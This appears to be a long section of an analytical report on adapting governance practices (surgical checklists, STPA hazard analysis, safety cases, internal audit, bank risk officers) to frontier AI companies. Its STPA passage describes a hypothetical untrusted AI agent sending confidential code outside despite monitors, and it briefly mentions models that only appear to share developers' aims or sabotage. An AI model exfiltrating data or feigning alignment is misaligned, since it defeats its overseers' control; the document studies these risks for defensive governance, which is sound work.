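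However, the scores measure what companies wrote in public documents. One comparison also gives some support to the view that AI companies are too different. Microsoft and Amazon, large companies with established corporate governance, scored 25 and 21 percent for risk governance, below Anthropic at 49 and OpenAI at 35. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need its own governance practices. They also suggest that Microsoft and Amazon may not have put their existing experience into these documents, or may have felt less pressure to be specific. The scores cannot show which explanation is right.

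Two of the differences do concern organisation directly. Fast releases change when auditors and directors must do their work, and because no outside authority sets limits, a developer's board must judge its own tolerance for risk. Stelling and colleagues also mention strong competitive pressure, but the pressure on Boeing's safety staff shows that this is not unique to AI.

Poor methods for assessing risk can still reduce what good organisation achieves. An auditor is less useful to the board if nobody can tell whether a test measures the danger. But the auditor can at least report that the estimate is unreliable, so internal audit could still have some benefit.

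## The case for adapting one practice at a time

People who take the third position think the question has no general answer. An audit team, a method for finding hazards and a written safety argument work in different ways, so one may suit an AI company and another may not. They think a company should take one practice at a time, work out what each part does, change the parts that depend on the old industry, and test whether the new version reduces harm. Few writers defend this position as a theory, but researchers often assume it when they adapt a particular practice to AI.

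Few of those researchers have reached the testing stage. Hospitals have tested a practice partly inspired by aviation, and got very different results at different times.

### A checklist for surgeons

Advocates of checklists in surgery often pointed to aviation, where pilots read through a checklist before take-off. Researchers working with the World Health Organization (WHO) drew the surgical checklist's 19 items from WHO guidelines on surgery rather than copying the pilots' list. A surgical team confirms the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team checks that everyone has introduced themselves by name and role, that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing.

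Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with any major complication fell from 11 to 7 percent. Complications fell at every hospital, though at one of them only from 10.1 to 9.7 percent.

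Haynes and colleagues could not say exactly how the checklist had worked. The hospitals had to introduce a pause for the team to discuss the operation, and other studies had linked such pauses to fewer complications. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56 to 83 percent. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, but this doesn't rule out the effect, since staff knew about the study either way.

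The figures for individual hospitals make the result even harder to explain. The researchers tracked six of the safety steps. At one hospital, teams completed all six for 94 percent of patients before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. At the hospital where complications hardly changed, the share of patients who received all six steps rose from 1 to 18 percent.

Many health services adopted the surgical safety checklist without waiting for an explanation of why it worked. Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that four countries had already set up nationwide programmes when the results came out. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklists.

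From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

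The Ontario hospitals that copied the checklist may well have got a modest benefit from it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. But that range excludes anything like the near-halving of deaths in the first study. Canadian medicine probably doesn't explain the difference, since one of the eight hospitals in the first study was in Toronto.

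### Why Ontario got a different result

The simplest explanation is that surgical teams did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in 92 percent of operations at first and in at least 98 percent later, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist summarised in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell by about three-quarters among patients whose teams completed it, and did not fall among the others. But this comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit. A team rushing to save a dying patient may skip the checklist, so the patients without a completed one may have been in more danger from the start.

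Ontario's hospitals may also have received less help. In the first study, each hospital had a local project leader, the support of its managers, information about its own weaknesses and a visit from the researchers. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Urbach and colleagues point out that the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive training or used a longer set of lists covering the patient's whole stay. If training accounted for much of the effect, Ontario adopted the checklist without some of what made it effective.

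Another possibility is that a checklist helps most where care is worse to begin with, since a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time has less to gain from a reminder. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* suggests this explanation. It is a report from a large hospital in Chile, where patients' odds of dying were almost 30 percent lower after the hospital adopted the list. The explanation also fits some of the first study's results: deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at those in richer ones, and the second change was not statistically significant. But complications at the richer hospitals still fell by almost a third, so the quality of care beforehand cannot be the whole explanation.

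The first study may also have overestimated the effect. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and its staff knew about the experiment. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results. Defenders of the checklist replied that Ontario's researchers had measured its effect before teams had learned to use it well. Urbach and colleagues found similar results over longer periods, but this does not show how a team would perform after years of practice.

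Later studies also gave inconsistent results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them, including an American study in which staff received training, monitoring and coaching. In that study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but the overall death rate barely changed.

The evidence for checklists elsewhere in hospitals is weaker. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes two studies in emergency departments, both older than the WHO checklist. In one, a checklist made doctors more likely to write an order for a urinary catheter, but appropriate use of catheters did not rise significantly. In the other, a checklist for use after endoscopy coincided with a fall in the median hospital stay from seven days to three and a half. The review rated both studies at high risk of bias.

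The hospital studies support the third view's case for testing, since few people who read the 2009 results would have predicted the Ontario results. They give less support for separating a practice into parts, because researchers who had studied thousands of patients still could not say which parts of a 19-item list produced the benefit. An AI company that adapts a whole system of governance would know even less about which parts it can safely change.

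### Finding hazards at an AI company

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not require data on past failures or a fixed set of parts to inspect. Sceptics point out that AI companies lack such data and that a general-purpose model has no such parts. Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and other industries use STPA to find how a system can become dangerous even when every component works as designed. They look at which people or machines can give orders to which others, what information they have when they do, and how an order could do harm.

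*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI company whose developers use an AI agent to write code and run experiments. The agent can read confidential code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The company worries that the agent will send the code to outsiders.

The analyst first lists the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrates on the loss of intellectual property and the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to someone outside. Reversing this hazard gives the rule that the agent must not send such data to anyone outside, which the whole system has to enforce.

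Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. It includes the developers, the agent, the programs that monitor the agent, a person who inspects suspicious work, and the team responsible for the safeguards. Arrows show the orders each can give and the information that comes back. For example, the safeguards team can order the agent to be shut down.

The analyst then considers four ways each order could cause harm. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force too long or not long enough. For example, the safeguards team might leave the agent running while data leaks, shut it down for no reason, shut it down too late, or keep it off long after solving the problem.

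Finally, the analyst works out why someone would make such a mistake. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the safeguards team notices the agent trying to send code outside but delays the shutdown, because the company is under competitive pressure to finish an important project. He identifies four causes:

- The company's goal of fast research conflicts with its security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that it can let the agent finish its task safely if it watches more closely.
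- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- The people who decide underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent sends the code, and people at the company learn that they can override security rules when a project is urgent enough.

This example is relevant to risk governance because the analyst used a method for finding hazards and found a problem with lines of authority. The company could let security staff stop the agent without permission from research leaders, and an auditor could later check whether the staff had felt free to do so. The analyst did not need to know how often AI agents steal code or understand what happens inside the model.

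Mylius compared his results with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario and found several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the sketch's writers did not intend it to be complete. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His analysis is good evidence that people can use STPA on an AI company, but it doesn't show how likely any of the causes are or whether removing them would prevent leaks.

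STPA is also a weaker answer to the sceptic's complaint about risks that nobody has listed. Mylius starts from a list of 18 hazards and assumes that someone has already drawn it up. An analyst can then use the method to trace many ways a known danger could get past the safeguards. The analyst may notice new dangers in the process, but is unlikely to discover a model ability that nobody suspects.

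Two engineers at Google spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. Mylius quotes their finding that fixing the defects in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that the method can work outside the industries that adopted it first, and with modest effort. But the finding is a judgement made after the incidents, and one of the account's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

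Mylius proposes a similar pilot at an AI company. One or two people would analyse a single danger, compare their findings with the hazards the company already knew about, and record how long the work took. A company could easily spare the staff. It would learn whether STPA finds important hazards that its current methods miss, though not whether finding them prevents any harm.

### What safety cases lost on the way

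Mylius wants the hazards found with STPA to be used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which takes a safety engineering perspective, finds that AI researchers have left out much of what a safety case does in older industries.

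The main omission is the system's history. Engineers in those industries begin a safety case when they start developing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a single decision, the release of a finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during tests. An AI developer makes similar decisions early on, such as whether to remove information on weapons from the training data, and a safety case that begins with the finished model doesn't examine them.

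AI safety cases are also unclear about what counts as a hazard. An influential 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues focuses on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This makes it hard to classify a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal. The model might annoy a customer in one setting and endanger thousands of people in another, and the developer may not know in advance which will happen. Safety engineers would first record the wrong goal as a hazard, then estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm could be.

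Some AI safety cases also lack an argument. One template presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. If the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking tasks, the developer still has to explain in writing why the model would also fail against real networks, so that reviewers can check the explanation for mistakes.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticises an AI paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. It suggests that the care taken by the people who run a system matters more as the system becomes more capable and less transparent. If this is right, a developer can't replace good governance with better tests as its models improve.

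These omissions weaken the reason for borrowing safety cases. AI researchers justify them by pointing to their long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If the AI versions leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer evidence that the AI versions work. This is probably the most serious objection to the third view, because a practice can keep its name and reputation after people have removed the parts that justified them.

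Even a practice that a company copies faithfully can fail. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. This danger is familiar in older industries. When Mylius urges AI companies to keep their analyses focused on action, he cites the official review that followed the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan.

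*Clear, Compelling Arguments* predicts that hazard logs, which record each danger and who is dealing with it, will suit AI developers well. It expresses more doubt about formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification, because engineers already struggle to apply them to much simpler programs. The paper does not conclude that AI companies should give up on safety cases or adopt every method from older industries.

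It also sketches its own case that a frontier AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. The case covers two dangers: that the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, and that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the developer has to present evidence from development, release and the period after release. For example, a developer that cannot remove all the information about such weapons from its training data might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add another safeguard because this training is imperfect. Someone at the company then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

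A safety case built throughout development is more complete than one based only on tests before release. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* judges AI safety cases by how well they follow established methods, not by results. It reports that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in a widely used notation, which shows that engineers accept the notation but not that it made the aircraft safer. Some of the changes AI researchers have made to the established methods may also be reasonable, because a developer with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it, even if nobody documented its early development properly.

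### Designing an internal audit team

A board that accepts the argument for internal audit still has to decide what the auditors will examine, who will do the work, how they will remain independent and what information they may see. The profession's standards leave many of these choices open.

The cheapest option is to audit how the company makes decisions. Auditors can read documents and interview people to find out whether the right person approved a release and had the right information. Their findings stay useful for some time, because lines of authority change more slowly than models. But a company can make decisions in an orderly way while its safeguards fail. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, yet it did not fix known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited in 2017.

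Auditors can therefore also examine the systems around a model. They might stage an attack to see whether the monitoring software raises an alarm and whether staff contain the attack in time. Auditors of computer systems have established methods for this, which an AI company could adopt with fewer changes. But such an audit would not show how often real users get past the model's refusals. For that, auditors would need to test the model itself, which takes scarcer skills and produces results that go out of date sooner. An audit team that leaves out any of these three subjects has to tell the board what it has not checked.

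The company can employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own employees learn how the company works and can handle secrets without taking them off its premises. But outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and an auditor recruited from the safety team has to wait before auditing safeguards she helped design. An outside firm can start sooner and has experience from other companies, but it has to see sensitive material and, like Enron's auditor, may also sell consulting services to the company it audits.

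Companies can change who does their internal audits as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later used a mixed team, and did most of the work in-house by 2024. A mixed team seems the best choice for most frontier AI developers. An employee would lead the team, report to the board, and bring in outside specialists for subjects that the permanent staff do not understand well enough. The company would have to decide in advance who is responsible for the findings and for checking that managers act on them.

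The auditors' conclusions depend heavily on what they see. They can learn what the company intends to do from policies and organisation charts. They need detailed procedures to judge whether a safeguard is well designed, and interviews and incident records to find out whether people use it. They may also need computer logs, test results or access to the model to check automated safeguards. More informative material is generally also more dangerous if it leaks, and stolen model weights could do great harm.

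Companies can give auditors partial access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, inspect the internal reasoning of two models, but limited how long it had and how much it could examine. METR, which also evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It relied mainly on the company's answers to a list of detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence itself. Such reviews protect secrets, but reviewers have to take more on trust. An auditor in this position should tell the board that she can offer only limited assurance.

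The company also has to choose how often to audit. High-risk areas usually get an audit every year, which may not be often enough for safeguards that change with each model. After an incident, the auditors could complete a quick review in six to eight weeks. They could also use software to check some safeguards continuously. But auditing too often takes up the time of the engineers who work on making the models safer.

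Each of these choices can adapt the audit but can also weaken it. If a developer employs well-qualified auditors who report to the board but shows them only its policies, they can confirm little more than that the policies exist. The organisation chart would not show that their access was limited.

### Testing an adapted practice

When a company adapts a practice, its staff are likely to complain most about the parts that delay their work or let others question their judgement, and these may be the parts that prevent accidents. The pause before an operation may be one reason fewer patients had complications in the first study, even though an experienced surgeon could see it as a formality. People should therefore not decide alone how to change a practice that is meant to check their own work.

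The hospital studies provide little guidance on how much change is too much. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* notes that American hospitals often altered the WHO list to suit their needs. In Ontario, the type of list made no substantial difference to the results. But 79 of the 92 hospitals that gave the researchers a copy of their list used a version of the same Canadian one, so there were few others to compare it with.

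Governance at AI companies would be much harder to test than a checklist in hospitals. Surgeons operate on so many people that a hospital can compare deaths before and after a change. Suppose each of ten AI companies has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Together they would cause one every five years on average. If internal audit halved the risk, they would cause one every ten years. Researchers would need decades to detect even a benefit that large, and by then the companies and their models would have changed completely.

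Companies could test the effect on more frequent problems, such as data leaks or releases that skip a required test. A large developer could introduce audits in half of its product teams, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. However, people talk to colleagues and move between teams, so the teams without audits might change their habits too. Haynes and colleagues decided against assigning the checklist to operating rooms at random for a similar reason. Urbach and colleagues thought researchers could randomise larger groups instead. That makes sense for hospitals, but there are too few frontier AI developers to randomise whole companies.

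A developer could also plant known faults in its safety procedures and see whether the auditors find them. This would be a good test of the auditors' skill, but it would not show whether managers act on the findings or whether the planted faults resemble the ones that cause disasters. In the checklist study, the steps that researchers could easily track did not always improve along with the patients' health.

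Given these difficulties, AI companies would adopt almost nothing if they first had to show that a practice reduces disasters, so a strict version of the third view would be impractical. A more workable rule is that a company can try a cheap practice before anyone has measured its effect, as long as it does not give up another safeguard in return. For example, it was reasonable for hospitals to try the surgical checklist on the strength of one promising study, because each needed no more than a month to introduce it, at little cost. It would have been unreasonable for a hospital to dismiss its infection-control staff because it expected the checklist to reduce complications by a third.

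## How strong the findings are in their own industries

Researchers tested the surgical checklist by counting deaths before and after it was introduced. Few have tested risk governance in a comparable way. They have studied internal audit, risk officers and enterprise risk management at banks, insurers and other companies for years, but have mostly measured profits, share prices or managers' opinions.

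The adoption of the Three Lines Model is much better documented than its effect. In surveys from 2015 and 2021, large majorities of internal auditors said that their organisation used the model. Schuett points out that the 2015 figure excludes respondents unfamiliar with the model, so the share of all respondents was probably lower. He searched for but found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risks to an acceptable level, keeps the board informed about the size of the main risks, or helps a company comply with the rules on risk.

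The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, since companies might have dropped it if it were useless. But Schuett adds that it could reflect path dependence, meaning companies keep the model because they already have it. Bank supervisors also recommend the model, which gives banks another reason to keep it.

Schuett offers some explanations for the lack of evidence but calls them rather speculative. Researchers can't feasibly assign a governance scheme to some companies at random and withhold it from others. Companies also implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare, an argument he credits to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. And because practitioners care mainly about financial performance, researchers may have an incentive to study that instead of risk.

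### Audited and unaudited units

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) came closest to measuring risk among studies of internal audit. It compared audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. The heads of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk and a greater improvement in performance than the heads of the unaudited units. The perceived reductions in risk were greater at companies whose audit team had undergone a quality assurance review and served as a training ground for future managers. Schuett describes the sample as 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany.

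Comparing units within one company is a good design because the units share a chief executive, a board and the same year, so none of these can explain the difference between them. But auditors often go first to units where they suspect trouble, and a unit that has had an unusually bad year is likely to do better the next year whether or not an auditor visits. Matching audited units with similar unaudited ones removes this problem only if the researchers could see whatever had worried the auditors.

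A more serious problem is that the managers reported their own perceptions. Suppose the auditor visits the pump maker's software group and finds that several test reports lack signatures. The head of pump software corrects this and lowers her estimate of the risk from 6 out of 10 to 4, which a survey of managers would record as a success. But her tests still leave out patients who change the settings by hand, so just as many pumps deliver the wrong dose as before.

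The error can also go in the other direction. If the auditor had found the gap in the tests, the manager would have learned that her product was more dangerous than she thought, and she might have raised her estimate to 8 even while her engineers were making the pumps safer. Researchers could avoid both errors by keeping the same comparison but counting something that does not depend on a manager's opinion, such as the faults that customers report.

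Schuett also lists studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Another study on the list, by Steinbart and colleagues (2012), found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. These outcomes are more concrete than a manager's rating. Information security is perhaps the most relevant to an AI developer, because the theft of customers' data harms the customers as well as the company.

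### Auditors who help to run the business

When the Nasdaq stock exchange proposed requiring companies to have an internal audit team, it received 16 comment letters, 13 of them opposed. One of the main complaints was that too little evidence showed internal audit was worth its cost. Jiang, Messier and Wood (2020) recall this episode in *The Association between Internal Audit Operations-Related Services and Firm Operating Performance* and offer their study as new evidence.

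Researchers matched 268 heads of internal audit's answers to a 2010 worldwide survey with the published accounts of their companies, all of them listed on a stock exchange and outside the financial sector. They scored each audit team on how much it did to improve the company's operations, for example by looking for waste or advising on strategy. Companies whose audit teams scored above the median earned a return on net operating assets (profit relative to the assets used in the business) about 4.5 percentage points higher than the others.

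That is a surprisingly large difference, since the median company in the sample earned only 4.6 percent. The accounts are also from 2009, when sales at the average company in the sample fell by 7 percent. Jiang and colleagues got similar results with data from 2008 to 2010, but those years were not normal either.

They also paired 43 high-scoring companies with 43 similar low-scoring companies in the same countries. The high scorers earned 5.1 percent on average, and the low scorers lost 1.6 percent. This difference narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, even on a test for a difference only in the expected direction. The effect was significant, however, in a regression on the same pairs that controlled for other differences between the companies.

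Schuett cites this study as evidence that internal audit is associated with better financial performance. But heads of internal audit answered the survey, so every company in the sample had one. The researchers compared internal audit teams that did more operational work with teams that did less. Their result doesn't show what a company without internal auditors would gain by hiring some.

The association also has two limits that matter for AI companies. It appeared only at companies that compete on cost and efficiency, not at those that compete on new products. It was weaker at companies that outsourced more than a quarter of their internal audit work, which is relevant to a developer that plans to rely heavily on outside specialists.

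These two studies are not fully independent. David Wood co-wrote both, and the research foundation of the IIA, the internal auditors' own association, supplied the survey data on operational work.

### The Three Lines Model and enterprise risk management

*Conjoint effects of interacting strategy-making processes and lines of defense practices* (Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi, 2022) comes closest to testing the Three Lines Model. It used a survey of companies among the 500 largest in Denmark. According to Schuett, it found that companies that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely performed better financially. The result doesn't cover the third line, internal audit, and it concerns financial performance rather than risk.

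Copenhagen Business School, the researchers' university, presents the same survey as a study of enterprise risk management. Its summary, *Torben Juul Andersen co-authors new article*, reports that companies with formal risk management performed better, but that performance was more strongly associated with letting local units respond to events as they happened and with strategic planning at the centre. Anyone adding up the evidence should therefore count this survey once, not separately for the Three Lines Model and enterprise risk management.

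Torben Juul Andersen, the lead researcher, concludes from it that formal guidelines are insufficient when events take a company by surprise, and that they "provide a false sense of security" (*A new approach to enterprise risk management*, university press release, 2022). This is plausible, but a link between local responses and performance doesn't establish it, because companies that let local managers act quickly may perform better only because they have better local managers.

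The best-known estimate of the value of enterprise risk management comes from insurance. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011) studied listed American insurers and found that those with an enterprise risk management programme were worth roughly 20 percent more, as measured by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Investors may pay more for these insurers because they think they are less likely to fail, or because the insurers are well managed in other ways and good managers are more likely to adopt such a programme.

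Jiang and colleagues cite a similar result by Baxter and others (2013), who rated the quality of companies' risk management on a scale from 1 to 6. Each additional point was associated with a return on assets about 1.4 percentage points higher. Like the figure for insurers, this measures financial success, and the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

Some newer research doesn't address effects either. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026) announces a survey-based report on how changes in risk management affect the roles of the two functions and the boundary between them. The report may help a company divide the work, but it doesn't show whether dividing it well prevents losses.

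### Risk officers at American banks

The strongest evidence on risk governance comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They went through each bank's annual filings and gave it a yearly score for the strength and independence of its risk management. Their score combined six facts:

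- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average one

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. For each bank and year, they averaged the fall in share price over the worst 5 percent of trading days, about a dozen days. For the average bank, this was 4.7 percent.

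Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, as well as a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, after the researchers controlled for size, capital and other differences between banks.

This evidence is better than a survey of managers because share prices and loan records don't depend on what managers think of their own controls. The researchers also scored the banks on the controls they had before the crisis, so banks that came through it well can't have produced the result by describing their controls more favourably afterwards.

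The study also shows that adoption figures can reveal little about how risk governance differs between banks. Only 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them had one by 2008, including those that did badly in the crisis. The banks still differed in how senior the officer was and in how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. In more than two-thirds of cases, counting each bank once for every year, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

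Pay is a rough guide to a risk officer's power. Listed companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases. In the other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. They argue that this probably overstates the pay of weaker risk officers and so makes any benefit of strong ones harder to detect.

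*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, instead of to the chief executive, had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis. This fits the argument that directors need information that the chief executive has not filtered, although the outcomes measured are again financial.

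### Cautious banks and powerful risk officers

A powerful risk officer may be a sign that a bank is cautious rather than the reason for its caution. In an invented example, 10 of 100 cautious banks and 40 of 100 aggressive banks get into serious trouble in a crisis, and risk officers make no difference to any of them. But 80 of the cautious banks and only 20 of the aggressive ones have given their risk officer real power. About 16% of the banks with powerful risk officers would then get into serious trouble, compared with about 34% of the others, so the officers would appear to protect banks even though they had no effect.

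Among the 100 banks with a powerful risk officer, 16 later get into trouble, 8 of them cautious and 8 aggressive. Among the other 100 banks, 34 get into trouble. A researcher who compared these groups would conclude that powerful risk officers cut the risk of trouble by more than half, when they have no effect on it.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in how banks behaved after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. If banks adjust their controls to their risks, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their controls afterwards. Instead, banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks from 1999 to 2009 and did not improve it any faster. This suggests that a bank's culture changes slowly and shapes both its risks and its controls, as in the invented example.

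The bias can also make controls look less useful than they are. Banks with large derivatives trading operations or little capital tended to have higher scores, presumably because they had more risk to manage. If riskier banks hire the strongest risk officers, a simple comparison of banks will understate the officers' benefit.

Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of the problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years. This removes the influence of anything about a bank that doesn't change, which may include its culture. But after a scare, a bank's managers may sell its riskiest assets and promote its risk officer in the same year. The drop in risk from the sale would then look like an effect of the promotion.

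The researchers think that risk officers do restrain risk, but that changes in a bank's attitude to risk also affect both its risks and its controls. They admit that the two effects are very difficult to separate, though further statistical tests persuaded them that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result. There is a good case that strong risk management helped these banks, but the true effect could be much smaller than the association.

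A later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015), qualifies the finding: a strong risk function can restrain tail risk if it is compatible with an appropriate business model and culture. A company can appoint a risk officer within months, but it cannot acquire a suitable culture in the same way.

The study by Jiang and colleagues has a similar problem, because profitable companies may be able to afford more ambitious auditors. The study found that a company's past profits did not predict how much operational work its auditors did, which is somewhat reassuring. It also used the typical practice in each country to help predict what a company's auditors would do. This works only if national auditing habits are not linked to profits in some other way, for instance because countries with ambitious auditors also have better-trained managers.

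### Whose losses the studies count

Most of these researchers measured what happened to the company. Jiang and colleagues describe a real audit in which internal auditors found that a purchasing department did not watch closely enough for suppliers that might go bankrupt. Managers improved the monitoring and arranged back-up solutions. The work was useful, but it addressed a danger mainly to the company.

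The pump maker's interests can differ from those of its patients. Suppose it has time to prevent only one of two equally likely problems this year. If a supplier went bankrupt, the company would lose $10 million in sales. If a rare dosing error occurred, it would pay $1 million in compensation, but three patients would die. An audit team that persuaded managers to deal with the supplier would do more for profits, so it would appear more effective in a study of profits. If the team instead delayed an update for a month to remove the dosing error, sales would suffer and the team might appear to have failed in the same study.

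A bank's share price can also fail to reflect harm to other people. If a government rescues a large bank in a crisis, shareholders may lose less because taxpayers pay for some of the bank's mistakes. The rescue would then lower the bank's tail risk as Ellul and Yerramilli measure it.

Some of the evidence from banking extends to people outside the bank. A household that defaults on its mortgage may lose its home. Ellul and Yerramilli found a smaller share of bad loans at banks with strong risk management. They also cite research by Keys and others that found mortgages were less likely to default if the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. These findings probably come closest to measuring harm to third parties. But the lender also loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has its own reason to prevent defaults.

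How closely a company's losses match the harm to other people depends on the kind of harm. When an airliner crashes, passengers die and the airline loses an aircraft and much of its reputation, so a practice that protects the airline from crashes also protects its passengers. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer may lose very little. Schuett notes that private and public interests align only occasionally. Findings about company losses are least useful for judging harm to the public when those interests diverge.

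### When a failure counts against the model

Arndorfer and Minto based their criticism of the Three Lines Model on what had gone wrong at banks. Schuett summarises four weaknesses that they identified:

- People in the first line often had more to gain from making profits than from reducing risk.
- Second-line staff were often too close to the profit-seekers and could come to share their attitude to risk.
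- Second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the first line.
- Internal audit depended on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors, which might be inadequate.

Other critics think the scheme itself can create problems. Davies and Zhivitskaya report the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Zhivitskaya adds that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

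A common reply is that banks implemented the model poorly. Schuett mentions this as a possible reason it did not prevent past scandals, and he does not think the criticisms discredit the model as a whole. The cases Arndorfer and Minto describe partly support him. More persistent control staff at Société Générale and quicker auditors at UBS might have limited the losses without any change to the banks' structure.

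But if defenders credit the model with every success and blame every failure on poor implementation, no evidence could count against it. A fair test would define good implementation in advance, score companies on it and then see how they fared. Ellul and Yerramilli did something close to this for one part of the model, scoring the strength of banks' risk management separately from their later losses.

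The reply is also more convincing about skills than about incentives. A bank can train its risk staff and hire better auditors without changing the model. But the model does not determine traders' bonuses, so a bank could staff all three lines with capable people and still reward its traders for risks that earn money this year and ruin the bank five years later. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that some traders' pay rewards risk so heavily that risk officers cannot restrain them.

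Nobody has produced a sound estimate of how much the Three Lines Model reduces risk, so there is no effect size to apply to AI companies, however similar they may be to banks. There is better evidence that strong risk management reduces risk at banks, if not by how much. The confidence ratings in the table are judgements about whether each practice lowers risk for the company that adopts it. Confidence that the practice reduces harm to third parties would be low in every row.

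| Practice | Best evidence | Outcome measured | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of a business unit | Carcello and colleagues: audited units compared with similar unaudited units of the same company | Changes in risk and performance, as rated by the units' managers | Low to moderate |
| More operational work by internal auditors | Jiang and colleagues: 268 listed non-financial companies | Return on net operating assets | Low for risk; moderate for profit at companies that compete on cost |
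| Three Lines Model as a whole | No high-quality study of risk; Andersen and colleagues on the first two lines at large Danish companies | Financial performance | Very low |
| Strong, independent risk management at a bank | Ellul and Yerramilli: 72 American bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Falls in the share price on the worst days; bad loans; profits | Moderate |
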